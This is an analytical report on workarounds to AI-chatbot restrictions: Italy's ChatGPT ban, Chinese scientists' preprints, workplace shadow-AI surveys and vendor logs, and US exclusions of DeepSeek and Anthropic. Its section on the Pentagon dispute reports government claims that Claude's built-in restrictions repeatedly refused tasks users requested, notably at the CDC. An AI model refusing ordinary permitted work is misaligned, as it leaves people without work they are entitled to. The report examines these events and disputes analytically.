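Many Italians immediately started looking for ways around the ban. Searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 0-to-100 index of search interest on the first working day, and the average rise over that week was about 21 points. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that the number of people using one type of connection to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by roughly 10%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

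These figures cover all internet users in Italy, whatever they wanted the tools for. People who search for a tool may not install it, and those who already had one didn't need to search. The figures show that demand for other routes rose quickly, but nobody can convert them into a rerouting rate.

A block can measurably reduce output even when many users get around it. Suppose half of a country's developers use a chatbot and would each lose 10% of their output without it. If nobody got around the block, average output would fall by 5%. If 40% of those users did, it would fall by 3%. A researcher who sees only the 3% fall can't distinguish this case from one in which 30% of developers use the chatbot and none get around the block.

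Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by looking at the first week alone, when they expected few people to have found a way around the block. Output fell 8.7% that week, compared with 6.4% over all four weeks. They concluded that VPNs had not distorted their results much.

The same two numbers also allow a guess at how much use was rerouted. If nobody got round the ban in the first week and the harm to everyone else stayed the same, the smaller figure would mean that about a quarter of the affected use had come back on average. But the margins of error overlap heavily, so the difference between the two figures may not be real. Search interest in VPNs also peaked on the first working day, which undermines the assumption, shared by both readings, that nobody got round the ban in the first week. No study of the Italian ban has a better figure for individual users.

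Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether developers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't affect. Output fell by 5.2% on projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on those in other languages. They treated these results as similar, and statistically they are. The smaller drop for supported languages is still consistent with some switching. Switching wouldn't count as rerouting, since Copilot was still permitted, but it would have reduced the loss of output.

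Employers' own restrictions probably made it harder for some workers to get round a national block. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. Bertomeu and colleagues make a similar point about listed companies, whose staff may not be allowed to use such tools. Many people who write open-source code, by contrast, work for themselves or for small firms.

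The ban was also short, and people widely expected ChatGPT to return, so many could wait. A permanent block would give them more reason and more time to find a workaround.

### Scientists in countries without legal access

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs that scientists there were using it anyway. Asking them would not have worked well, because people tend to hide AI use even when it is legal. One study found that only one in 40 papers showing statistical evidence of AI use disclosed it (Times Higher Education, *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI*).

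Bao and colleagues looked for signs of ChatGPT use in the writing itself. They took thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart. Text from early ChatGPT had recognisable features, such as frequent use of the word "delve". They then ran the program on preprints, which are papers scientists post online before journal publication.

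By August 2023, the program found traces of ChatGPT in about 22.3% of preprints from China and 11.1% of those from countries with legal access. False alarms explain little of this. The program wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT existed, with no consistent bias against countries without access. Foreign co-authors don't explain it either, because in the main comparison a paper counted as "without access" only if none of its authors had legal access. However, an editor abroad who polished the text with ChatGPT would leave the same traces, so the figure may include papers by scientists who didn't get round the restriction themselves.

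In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it was the only major chatbot available to the public, the rate did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries. Over the full period, the rate in countries without access was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher in a sample drawn mostly from computing, mathematics and physics. The data run to March 2024, so they include months when people in China could legally use Baidu's Ernie Bot. The August 2023 figures are less affected by this, because Baidu had until then limited Ernie Bot to invited users.

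Greater demand could explain the higher use in countries with restrictions. A scientist in Shanghai who has to publish in English gains more from a tool that polishes English than a scientist in Chicago does, so use in China might have been even higher without the restrictions. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, such as China and South Korea. The countries with restrictions again had higher use over the full period, by 2.2 points.

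That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. South Korea and China differ in many ways besides access to ChatGPT, including how universities reward publication. ChatGPT was also never legally available in China, so researchers have no earlier period to compare with. In Italy, they could follow the same people as they lost access and later regained it.

Bao and colleagues are right that the restrictions failed to keep ChatGPT use low among Chinese scientists, but they have not shown that the restrictions had no effect. After subtracting about 2.5 points for false alarms, roughly 20% of Chinese preprints had traces of ChatGPT. Nobody observed what that share would have been without the restrictions. If it would have been 20% anyway, the restrictions prevented nothing, but if it would have been 40%, they prevented half of the use.

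### What has changed since 2023

The early restrictions on Chinese users came from both OpenAI, which refused to serve them, and Chinese authorities, who told social media platforms in February 2023 to remove workarounds, as Bertomeu and colleagues describe. The authorities acted gradually and through informal channels, so China's block has no clear starting date and researchers can't use it the way they used Italy's.

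American companies have since tightened their own rules. In July 2024, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI moved to block Chinese users of its programming interface after continued traffic from China. In September 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, barred companies that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported countries such as China, wherever they operate. This rule covers a Chinese company's office in Singapore, which a check on the user's location would miss. It should therefore reach more businesses, but it does little to stop a student from using a personal account.

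People's legal options have changed more. *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025), a study of how Chinese university students use foreign and domestic AI, reports that Chinese companies focused mainly on small and medium-sized models until late 2024. DeepSeek then matched ChatGPT's performance. A scientist in Beijing who wanted help with English had no major legal chatbot in January 2023 but can now choose from more than a thousand services on the CAC's list.

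China now has good domestic models, so the 2023 results probably overstate how much ordinary chatbot demand there still goes to unlisted foreign ones. The results may be more accurate for people who need something the listed models do badly or refuse to do.

Repeating the study of preprints wouldn't show how much unlisted use remains. Its program recognised the style of one early model, at a time when few people in China had any other. An abstract polished by AI in Beijing might now come from DeepSeek, Qwen or a foreign model, and researchers would have to tell these apart.

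A ban like Italy's would also work differently now. Italians who lost ChatGPT in 2023 had few other chatbots to try, but today they could switch to a permitted one within minutes. Because fewer people would bother to get around the ban, it might prevent more use of ChatGPT than it did in 2023 but affect people's work less.

### Who rerouted

The clearest case of users getting round a block is in China, where scientists' papers had traces of ChatGPT when few of them could legally use any chatbot. Some Italian internet users probably got round the ban there too, judging by the searches and the growth in Tor connections, but nobody knows how many were developers. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) analysed 15,005 Italian posts on X about ChatGPT from around the time of the ban. Most opinions of the ban were negative, and some users helped each other look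 for ways round it. People who post about a chatbot are likely to be among its keenest users, and their posts don't show whether they managed to get round the ban.

Technical skill alone doesn't seem to be enough to get users round a ban. Bertomeu and colleagues report that the fall in forecasts was larger among analysts with a technical background, who should have found the ban easier to get round. These analysts may have relied on ChatGPT more to begin with, or their employers may have controlled their computers. A self-employed programmer, by contrast, has the skill, a strong reason to use it, and a computer that nobody else manages.

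Most people lack at least one of these. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and birthday messages can wait a month or do without. Research on digital piracy cited by Bao and colleagues suggests that bans can make use difficult enough to deter casual users even when professionals carry on. Rerouting rates among programmers or scientists are therefore likely to overstate the rate among the general public, and a block that barely affects a laboratory could still stop a good deal of everyday use.

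## Workplaces: surveys and network records of unapproved use

An employer's list of approved AI models ought to be easier to enforce than a government's, because the employer owns the laptops, runs the office network and can dismiss people who ignore its rules. But its control is mostly limited to the equipment it owns.

### How an employer enforces a list

Many employers begin with a written policy, which may set conditions for using a tool without forbidding it. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of privacy and ChatGPT at work, compared 121 people whose organisations had no ChatGPT policy with 103 whose organisations did. Its questionnaire listed typical conditions, such as limiting ChatGPT to certain departments, requiring training first, and removing personal details from prompts. An employer can easily check who has had the training but mostly has to trust staff to remove the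 personal details.

Technical enforcement usually starts when the employer buys a business version of a chatbot, under a contract that can bar the supplier from training models on the company's data. Employees log in through single sign-on, which lets them open every approved tool with one company account. An administrator can see who has access and end it when somebody leaves. But single sign-on doesn't stop employees from using other tools, or from opening the same chatbot with a personal account, which the company's contract doesn't cover.

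Employers can also limit company laptops to listed programs and browser extensions, but they can't do this on employees' own phones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Gene Walinski, a Home Depot employee who consults an AI assistant on his phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions about electrical supplies. Home Depot may not object, but if the phone uses mobile data, the company has no record of it.

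A web filter compares each address an employee visits with a list, then allows the page, blocks it or shows a warning. This works badly when approved and unapproved use share an address. For example, personal and company ChatGPT accounts connect to the same site, so either the filter has to inspect the traffic to tell them apart or the supplier has to reject outside accounts on the employer's behalf.

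AI features inside approved software cause a similar problem. If the maker of a video-meeting program adds an AI assistant, the traffic still goes to an address the employer approved years ago. About 95% of users in European companies use applications with built-in AI features, according to Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review of risks to critical infrastructure, lists such features among the reasons organisations lose track of what their staff use.

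An employer can set up a gateway for software that calls a model directly. Programmers send their requests to one internal address. The gateway holds the passwords for outside models and forwards a request only if the model is on the list. Cloud companies offer catalogues that work in much the same way, because an administrator can choose which models are available. Netskope, a cloud security company, found that 33% of organisations used OpenAI's services through Microsoft's Azure, 27% used Amazon Bedrock and 10% used Google's Vertex AI.

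A gateway tightly controls programs that have no other way to reach a model, but coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, often have one. Many let the user choose among models from several companies, and a programmer can give the agent a personal password that bypasses the gateway. If the agent's maker forwards requests to different models from its own servers, the employer's filter records only the maker's address. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) therefore presents a detector that looks for unapproved agents on the company's computers themselves. A model that runs entirely on the laptop produces no outside traffic to filter.

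Many technical controls are also looser than an allowlist. Netskope reports that 90% of organisations block some AI apps and the average organisation actively blocks ten. The count of ten includes only apps that somebody tried to open, so the full list of forbidden apps may be longer. But Netskope expected more organisations to start blocking everything outside an approved list in 2026, which suggests that many still allowed any app they hadn't specifically blocked.

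### What workers report

The largest survey of rule-breaking is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Over 32,000 of them were workers, by Melbourne Business School's count. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, helped fund the survey, but the university team ran it independently.

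The survey asked employees who used AI how often they had used it at work "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". 44% said at least rarely, and 31% said sometimes or more often. About 73% of all employees used AI at work at least a few times a year. If those were the people who answered, the 44% is roughly 32% of all employees.

Breaking a policy is also different from using an unlisted tool. Someone who pastes customer records into the approved chatbot may be breaking the policy. Using a free chatbot breaks no policy if the company doesn't have one, and 41% of employees said their organisation had neither a policy guiding the use of generative AI nor a ban on it. Another 34% said it had a guiding policy, 6% said it had a ban, and 19% didn't know.

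In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 67% of AI users whose employers had banned generative AI reported breaking policies or uploading sensitive or copyrighted material, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. They suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, but the comparison is misleading because it leaves out everyone who obeyed the ban and stopped using AI.

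Suppose two companies have 100 employees each. At the company without a policy, 70 people use AI and 33% of them, about 23, do one of these things. At the company with a ban, only 20 people use AI and 67% of them, about 13, do so. The rate among users is twice as high under the ban, but the number of people doing so is more than 40% lower. The figures of 70 and 20 users are invented, and the survey's percentages are equally consistent with this example and with a ban that nobody obeyed.

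The direction of cause is also unclear. *Detecting Shadow AI* recounts that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. If other employers also imposed bans in response to careless use, we would expect more careless use at companies with bans, even if the bans reduced it.

Official statistics mostly count people who use AI, whether or not their employers approve. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of American workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks by March 2026. About 30% of those users hadn't used it in the previous week, so weekly use was closer to 39% of workers. Statistics Canada found that the share of workers using generative AI rose from 17% in September 2024 to 30% in July 2025.

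In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees. Half said they used AI in their role at least a few times a year, while 41% said their organisation had adopted it, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. Gallup inferred from a similar gap in 2025 that some employees were using personal tools or didn't know what their employer had adopted, HR Dive reported. But the nine-point gap in 2026 doesn't measure the size of either group, or the amount of unapproved use. Some people at organisations that have adopted AI never use it, and some employers allow outside tools without adopting any of their own.

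*Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) provides the best academic evidence on where employees' AI tools come from. It uses a representative German survey from the second half of 2024, with about 9,400 usable interviews. In the survey, 64% of employees used AI at work at least occasionally, but only about a third of those users said their employer had introduced their main AI tool. Roughly 43% of all employees therefore relied mainly on a tool their employer hadn't introduced.

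Much of that use probably broke no rule. According to Bitkom, the German digital industry association, 15% of companies had rules on AI tools in 2024 and 23% had them in 2025. Large companies may be more likely to have rules, so the share of employees covered by rules was perhaps higher.

### Loose definitions and hidden use

Commercial surveys, each worded differently, tend to produce higher numbers. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) covers one from the career website Resume Now and another from Okta, which sells software for managing logins. The finding on secret use that Udinmwen reported comes from a survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an earlier survey by LinkedIn and Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant to employers.

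| Survey | Date and sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Late 2024 to January 2025, workers in 47 countries | Use that broke a policy, at least rarely | 44% of AI users |
| Arntz and colleagues | July to December 2024, about 9,400 employees in Germany | Main AI tool not introduced by the employer | About two-thirds of AI users |
| Microsoft and LinkedIn | 2024, 31,000 people | Bringing their own AI tools to work | 78% of AI users |
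| Resume Now | May 2026, 1,020 employees | Using personally sourced AI tools | 76% |
| Okta | Reported June 2026 | Using tools the employer hasn't approved | 52% |
| PagerDuty | Reported June 2026, office workers | Secretly using banned tools | About two-thirds |

The two highest figures measure who supplied the tool, not whether the employer objected. In the Resume Now survey, 52% of workers said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. Many of these workers had little choice but to find their own, and their employers may have expected them to.

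Surveys give very different figures even for how many workers use AI. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* found that 32% of British workers say they use AI for their job. Focaldata's *Workforce AI Tracker* (2026) put the figure at 65% for Britain and the United States together, but it counted anyone who had used AI in their job even once.

Loose definitions inflate survey estimates of unapproved use, but some employees underreport it out of embarrassment or fear. In the Melbourne survey, 61% of employees who used AI had avoided revealing it. The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues think it may understate misuse. It also found that 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, so they couldn't have accurately reported whether their use was approved.

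Interviews give a better idea of what people hide. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes how blind and low-vision software professionals use generative AI at work. Eight worked for companies that disallowed it, and some of them admitted using it secretly. Three participants used it on personal laptops instead of their work computers. One participant, to whom colleagues sometimes report, had ignored other people's use and expected to keep doing so. These workers had an unusually strong reason to break the rules, because they feared that without AI they would be slower than their colleagues. Their accounts show how a ban can fail even when the filter works, but not how often this happens.

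### What network records add

Most published network logs come from companies that sell tools for finding and blocking unapproved AI, and these companies benefit when employers worry about it. Their records also cover only organisations that have bought such tools, and those organisations probably have tighter controls than a typical small business.

Netskope has published the most detailed records. They cover its customers from October 2024 to October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie, and distinguish personal accounts from employer-managed ones. Help Net Security reported separate figures for Europe.

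| Account | All regions, before | All regions, after | Europe, before | Europe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 78% | 47% | 79% | 43% |
| Managed by the employer | 25% | 62% | 28% | 72% |
| Both | 4% | 9% | 7% | 15% |

Netskope calls the shift to managed accounts encouraging, but the number of people using generative AI roughly tripled in the average organisation over the same year. An organisation that started with 100 users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would have about 300 users a year later, with 141 of them (47%) on personal accounts. The number of people on personal accounts would have risen by about 80% even though their share fell. This estimate is rough because it treats Netskope's averages as if they described one organisation.

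Other vendors' figures are hard to reconcile with these. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that 67% of users reach AI services through non-corporate accounts on corporate devices, 20 percentage points above Netskope's figure. Akamai (2026), which also sells security products, reports that nearly half of enterprise AI use bypasses corporate security. Each company has different customers and counts different things, so averaging the three figures would be meaningless.

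Verizon also describes the same 45% figure in two ways. Its 2026 breach report, as quoted by National Law Review, says that 45% of employees regularly use AI on corporate devices, "authorized or not". *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's press release for the report, gives 45% as the share using "unapproved" AI. Someone who uses only the company's licensed chatbot would count under the first description but not the second. The report's wording is safer to rely on, and under that wording the 45% is not a rate of unapproved use.

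In Netskope's logs, the average organisation went from using six AI apps to using eight in a year, while the number of AI apps Netskope tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600. Netskope argues that this shows blocking works. But employees wouldn't have taken up hundreds of new apps even without blocking, so the small rise is weak evidence that it works. In the 1% of organisations using the most apps, the number rose from 47 to 89. Netskope attributes this to laxer controls, though these organisations may also be larger or do more technical work.

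The logs are more useful as evidence that blocks stop people from using particular products. Netskope counts a block as active only if it has prevented somebody from using the app, and 43% of organisations were actively blocking DeepSeek. The logs don't show whether blocked users then gave up or used a phone instead.

Demand from staff may also change the approved list. Grok was once among the AI apps that organisations blocked most often, but Netskope found that the share of organisations using it had risen to 28% as more of them tried it. If an employer approves a tool because staff keep asking for it, unapproved use falls even if staff use the same tools as before.

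### What happens when employers encourage AI

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares similar workers in Denmark under different employer policies, which surveys of rule-breaking and vendors' logs do not do. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as software development, teaching and office work. About 43% of these workers' employers encouraged chatbot use, 21% allowed it and 6% prohibited it.

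Humlum and Vestergaard then compared workers in the same occupation, adjusting for age, gender and experience.

| What the employer did | Share of workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use was 7% among workers whose employers did none of these things and 28% among those whose employers did all three. The results held when Humlum and Vestergaard adjusted for the type of company and each worker's tasks, and when they used co-workers' descriptions of the employer's policy. They still treat the results as descriptive, since an employer may encourage chatbots because its staff were already keen on them.

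The comparison relevant to lists is between 57% and 76%. Providing an approved tool was associated with less additional use than simply telling people they were welcome to use AI. An outside tool isn't necessarily an unapproved one, because about 39% of the employers who encouraged chatbots had no company version, so staff who followed their advice had to use an outside one.

The study provides little evidence about bans. The 41% comes from a group that includes employers who prohibited chatbots, allowed them, or had no rule, so it can't be read as the rate of use under a ban. It also counts use of any chatbot, so it wouldn't change if a worker switched from a personal ChatGPT account to the company's version.

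### Does an approved tool work better than a block?

Security companies often say that employers should offer a good approved tool instead of banning AI. Harish Peri, an Okta executive quoted in Human Resources Director, says that bans tend to backfire by pushing use out of sight. Okta sells products for the managed access he recommends. His claim also doesn't separate how much use a ban prevents from how much it hides. If a ban stopped half of all use and drove the other half onto phones, the remaining use would be harder to monitor, but total use would still have fallen by half.

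There is good reason to expect approved tools to do well because they can reduce unapproved use on equipment the employer doesn't control. Suppose half of all unapproved use happens on personal phones. A perfect filter on company equipment can prevent only the other half. An approved chatbot that people prefer for 60% of what they were doing with unapproved tools would prevent more, because they would have less reason to use their phones.

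Netskope's records fit this explanation. About 15% of people with a managed account also used a personal one (9% of all users, out of the 62% with a managed account), almost the same proportion as a year earlier. So the overlap that worries Netskope has grown mostly because there are more managed accounts. In Europe the proportion fell slightly, from 25% to 21%. Netskope suggests that people who switch between accounts want features or convenience that their employer's version lacks. If so, the quality of the approved tool matters.

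The Melbourne survey suggests more overlap. Among employees who used AI, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. At least 12% must therefore have used both, or about 29% of those who used an employer's tool. The survey could include use on phones and home computers, which may explain why the figure is higher than Netskope's. However, it covers different countries and companies, and some of those employers will have allowed the free tools.

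Approved tools seem to replace a good deal of personal use, but nobody has shown that they replace more than blocking prevents. The companies in Netskope's data added managed accounts and tightened their controls in the same year, so its figures don't show how much each contributed. The two measures probably also strengthen each other, because staff accept a block more readily when they have an approved chatbot, and the block gives them a reason to use it.

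An employer with enough staff could test whether providing an approved chatbot or blocking outside ones reduces unapproved use. It could randomly assign teams to receive the approved chatbot, the block, both, or neither. Logs and an anonymous survey that asked about phones would then show which teams used unapproved tools least. Part of this is already practical, since Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 experiment by Dillon and colleagues that offered Microsoft Copilot to randomly chosen workers. Whether workers took up the offer depended heavily on their firm, so a result from one employer might not hold at another.

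Some employers may have no acceptable substitute to offer. Humlum and Vestergaard found that bans persisted in occupations that handle sensitive data, such as financial advice, or that demand factual accuracy, such as law. A company chatbot with a strict contract can address concerns about data. But an employer who doubts that any chatbot is accurate enough has none to approve, and must rely on the filter and on staff not using chatbots on their phones.

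## Government purchasing: case reports of listed and banned models

Government employees can open an unapproved chatbot on a phone as easily as other employees can. But agencies have more power over their suppliers than most employers do, because federal contracts can specify which products a supplier may use for the work. The fullest records come from the United States, where in 2026 the government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and tried to remove Claude, an American model that the military had used since 2024.

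### How an AI service gets on and off the lists

An AI service usually needs FedRAMP certification, acceptance of the risk by the employee's agency, and a contract before a US federal employee can use it. The contract can be the agency's own or one negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office. Some agencies also keep their own lists of approved products.

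US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Claude received FedRAMP's "High" authorisation in June 2025, along with the military equivalent for sensitive unclassified work. In July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August GSA announced a deal to supply all three branches of government. The June authorisation may have widened the use of Claude, but it can't explain why agencies started using it, because they were already doing so in 2024.

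Shared platforms can also limit which models get used. The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users, Nextgov reported in July 2026. If the Pentagon leaves a model off the platform, those users lose the easiest way to reach it, even if no rule forbids the model. Agencies can also set conditions in their contracts. GSA released the final wording of a contract clause on AI in October 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

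The exclusion orders described earlier grew out of a 2017 directive that barred agencies from using products from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, passed in 2018, created two ways to impose a ban.

The first route, which led to DeepSeek's ban, goes through the interagency Federal Acquisition Security Council. The council takes referrals from inside and outside the government, reviews the evidence and recommends an exclusion. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The first order, issued in 2025, excluded the Swiss cybersecurity company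 Acronis from intelligence contracts only.

Under the second route, an agency head can exclude a supplier from the agency's own contracts and subcontracts without a recommendation from the council. The agency head must first determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Pentagon used this power against Anthropic.

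Council orders reach contractors through a standard clause. According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a contractor may not supply a banned product or use one in performing the contract, and must keep checking SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders. The clause leaves "use" unclear, as National Law Review noted after the Acronis order. If a company is building a website for an agency, its payroll office could probably use a banned model, because payroll isn't part of the contract. It is less clear whether a programmer would break the rule by asking the same model about one line of the website's code.

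### The DeepSeek order

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the DeepSeek order, with a release date of 24 July 2026. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny, the order requires civilian agencies to immediately exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement, including from approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They must also immediately remove any DeepSeek products they already have, or ask for an exception.

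The second duty, to remove the products, matters more for DeepSeek than it would for most suppliers because DeepSeek's models are mostly free (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). An employee can download a free model or open a free website without going through the purchasing office, so a ban on buying would miss that use. A duty to remove the products covers more of it, but only if the agency finds them. Until agencies finish removing them, the order encourages but doesn't require agencies to monitor their network traffic and flag unusual activity.

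Agencies that want to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing within 60 days of the order being issued. They must give a compelling justification, such as damage to mission-critical work, and describe any other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant the request. Counted from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. Agencies that received the order in July may not have been harmed by this, but a supplier that first read it in October would have been too late to ask its agency to apply.

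Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own apps and servers. The servers are in China, where the law gives the government broad access to private companies' systems. According to the order, the apps may track users, and prompts typed by federal employees could produce useful intelligence. DHS also cited critical vulnerabilities that researchers found in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

These reasons don't justify banning a copy of the model that runs on an agency's own computers, because prompts to it need not go to DeepSeek. For that case, DHS argued instead that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This claim is weaker than the one about the iPhone app because it describes a possibility and the app research doesn't test the models.

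The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase it doesn't define. It could mean any of the following:

- a product that sends users' questions to DeepSeek's servers
- a product that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model in an American data centre
- a product built on a model that another company adapted from DeepSeek's, or trained on its answers
- ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to help write the code

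The worries about Chinese servers clearly fit the first of these, and the worry about malware could extend to the second and perhaps the third. None of the stated reasons fits the fourth very well, although the words "developed using" could cover it. A cautious supplier may stop using DeepSeek for anything it sells to the government, while another could read the phrase narrowly and change nothing. Agencies would struggle to tell the difference, because a product's maker need not disclose which model it started from.

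China objected at once. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. The Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and promised to take "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed China's interests, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Analysts quoted in the article argued that agencies and contractors would have to pay more for AI.

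The order's effect on agencies depends on how much they were using DeepSeek, and neither the order nor the reports about it give a figure. The annual inventories of federal AI uses can't provide one because so many of them are incomplete. Use may already have been low. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes restrictions in early 2025, and a law of December 2025 targeted DeepSeek's use in intelligence agencies' national security systems. If a civilian agency had blocked DeepSeek before July 2026, the new order prevented little or no use there.

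Some of the earlier bans cover more kinds of use. One state's executive order, for example, applies to state-issued devices, contractors who use state equipment, and anyone on a state agency's wireless network. The last provision extends the ban to an employee's own phone, but only while it is connected to the office Wi-Fi.

South Korea also restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because of its data collection and the risk of leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Like the American order, this restriction did not apply to private use. A separate suspension of new app downloads that month, also prompted by worries about data, applied to the whole public.

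### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

DeepSeek is a foreign company with no known federal contract of any size to lose, whereas Anthropic is American, had passed the government's security checks and was already supplying the military.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, discussed a contract to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

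On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even outside their military work. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

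The two sides agree on most of these events but not on the reason for the label. The government says it could not rely on a supplier that might stop its product from working when the military needed it. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation then under way overseas. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, pointing to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court.

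Anthropic says the government punished it for disagreeing in public. During the negotiations, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Anthropic also says the limits on the military's version were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. The refusals the government cited most often occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic says it worked promptly to fix the problem.

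The main question is whether a limit that a supplier states openly, before the buyer signs, is a security risk or just a term the buyer dislikes. A buyer who dislikes a term can choose another supplier, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon was free to do so. The label went further by also restricting which suppliers the Pentagon's contractors could use.

Claude received FedRAMP's highest level of authorisation for unclassified work, and nine months later it was on a military blocklist. The FedRAMP approval didn't prevent this because a security authorisation doesn't determine whether a buyer will accept the supplier's terms.

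### How both court rulings can stand

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, District Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government on 27 August 2026. She found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had not given the company a fair hearing beforehand, and had no reasonable basis for the designation. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She also noted that, only days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

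On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a national security risk. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

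Both rulings can stand because Hegseth had used two different laws. Lin reviewed a designation under an older military purchasing law, together with the president's ban and the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The appeals court reviewed an exclusion under the 2018 Act. Under that Act, only the appeals court in Washington can hear challenges to such exclusions, so Lin could not have overturned this one.

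The laws also define the risk differently. The older law refers to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the 2018 Act covers manipulation by "any person". An American company with an open disagreement fits the second definition more easily than the first. But the difference in wording doesn't explain why the two courts also disagreed about the government's reasons for acting.

| Measure | Law or authority | Result |
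|---|---|---|
| Ban on all federal agencies using Claude | President's directive | Struck down in California |
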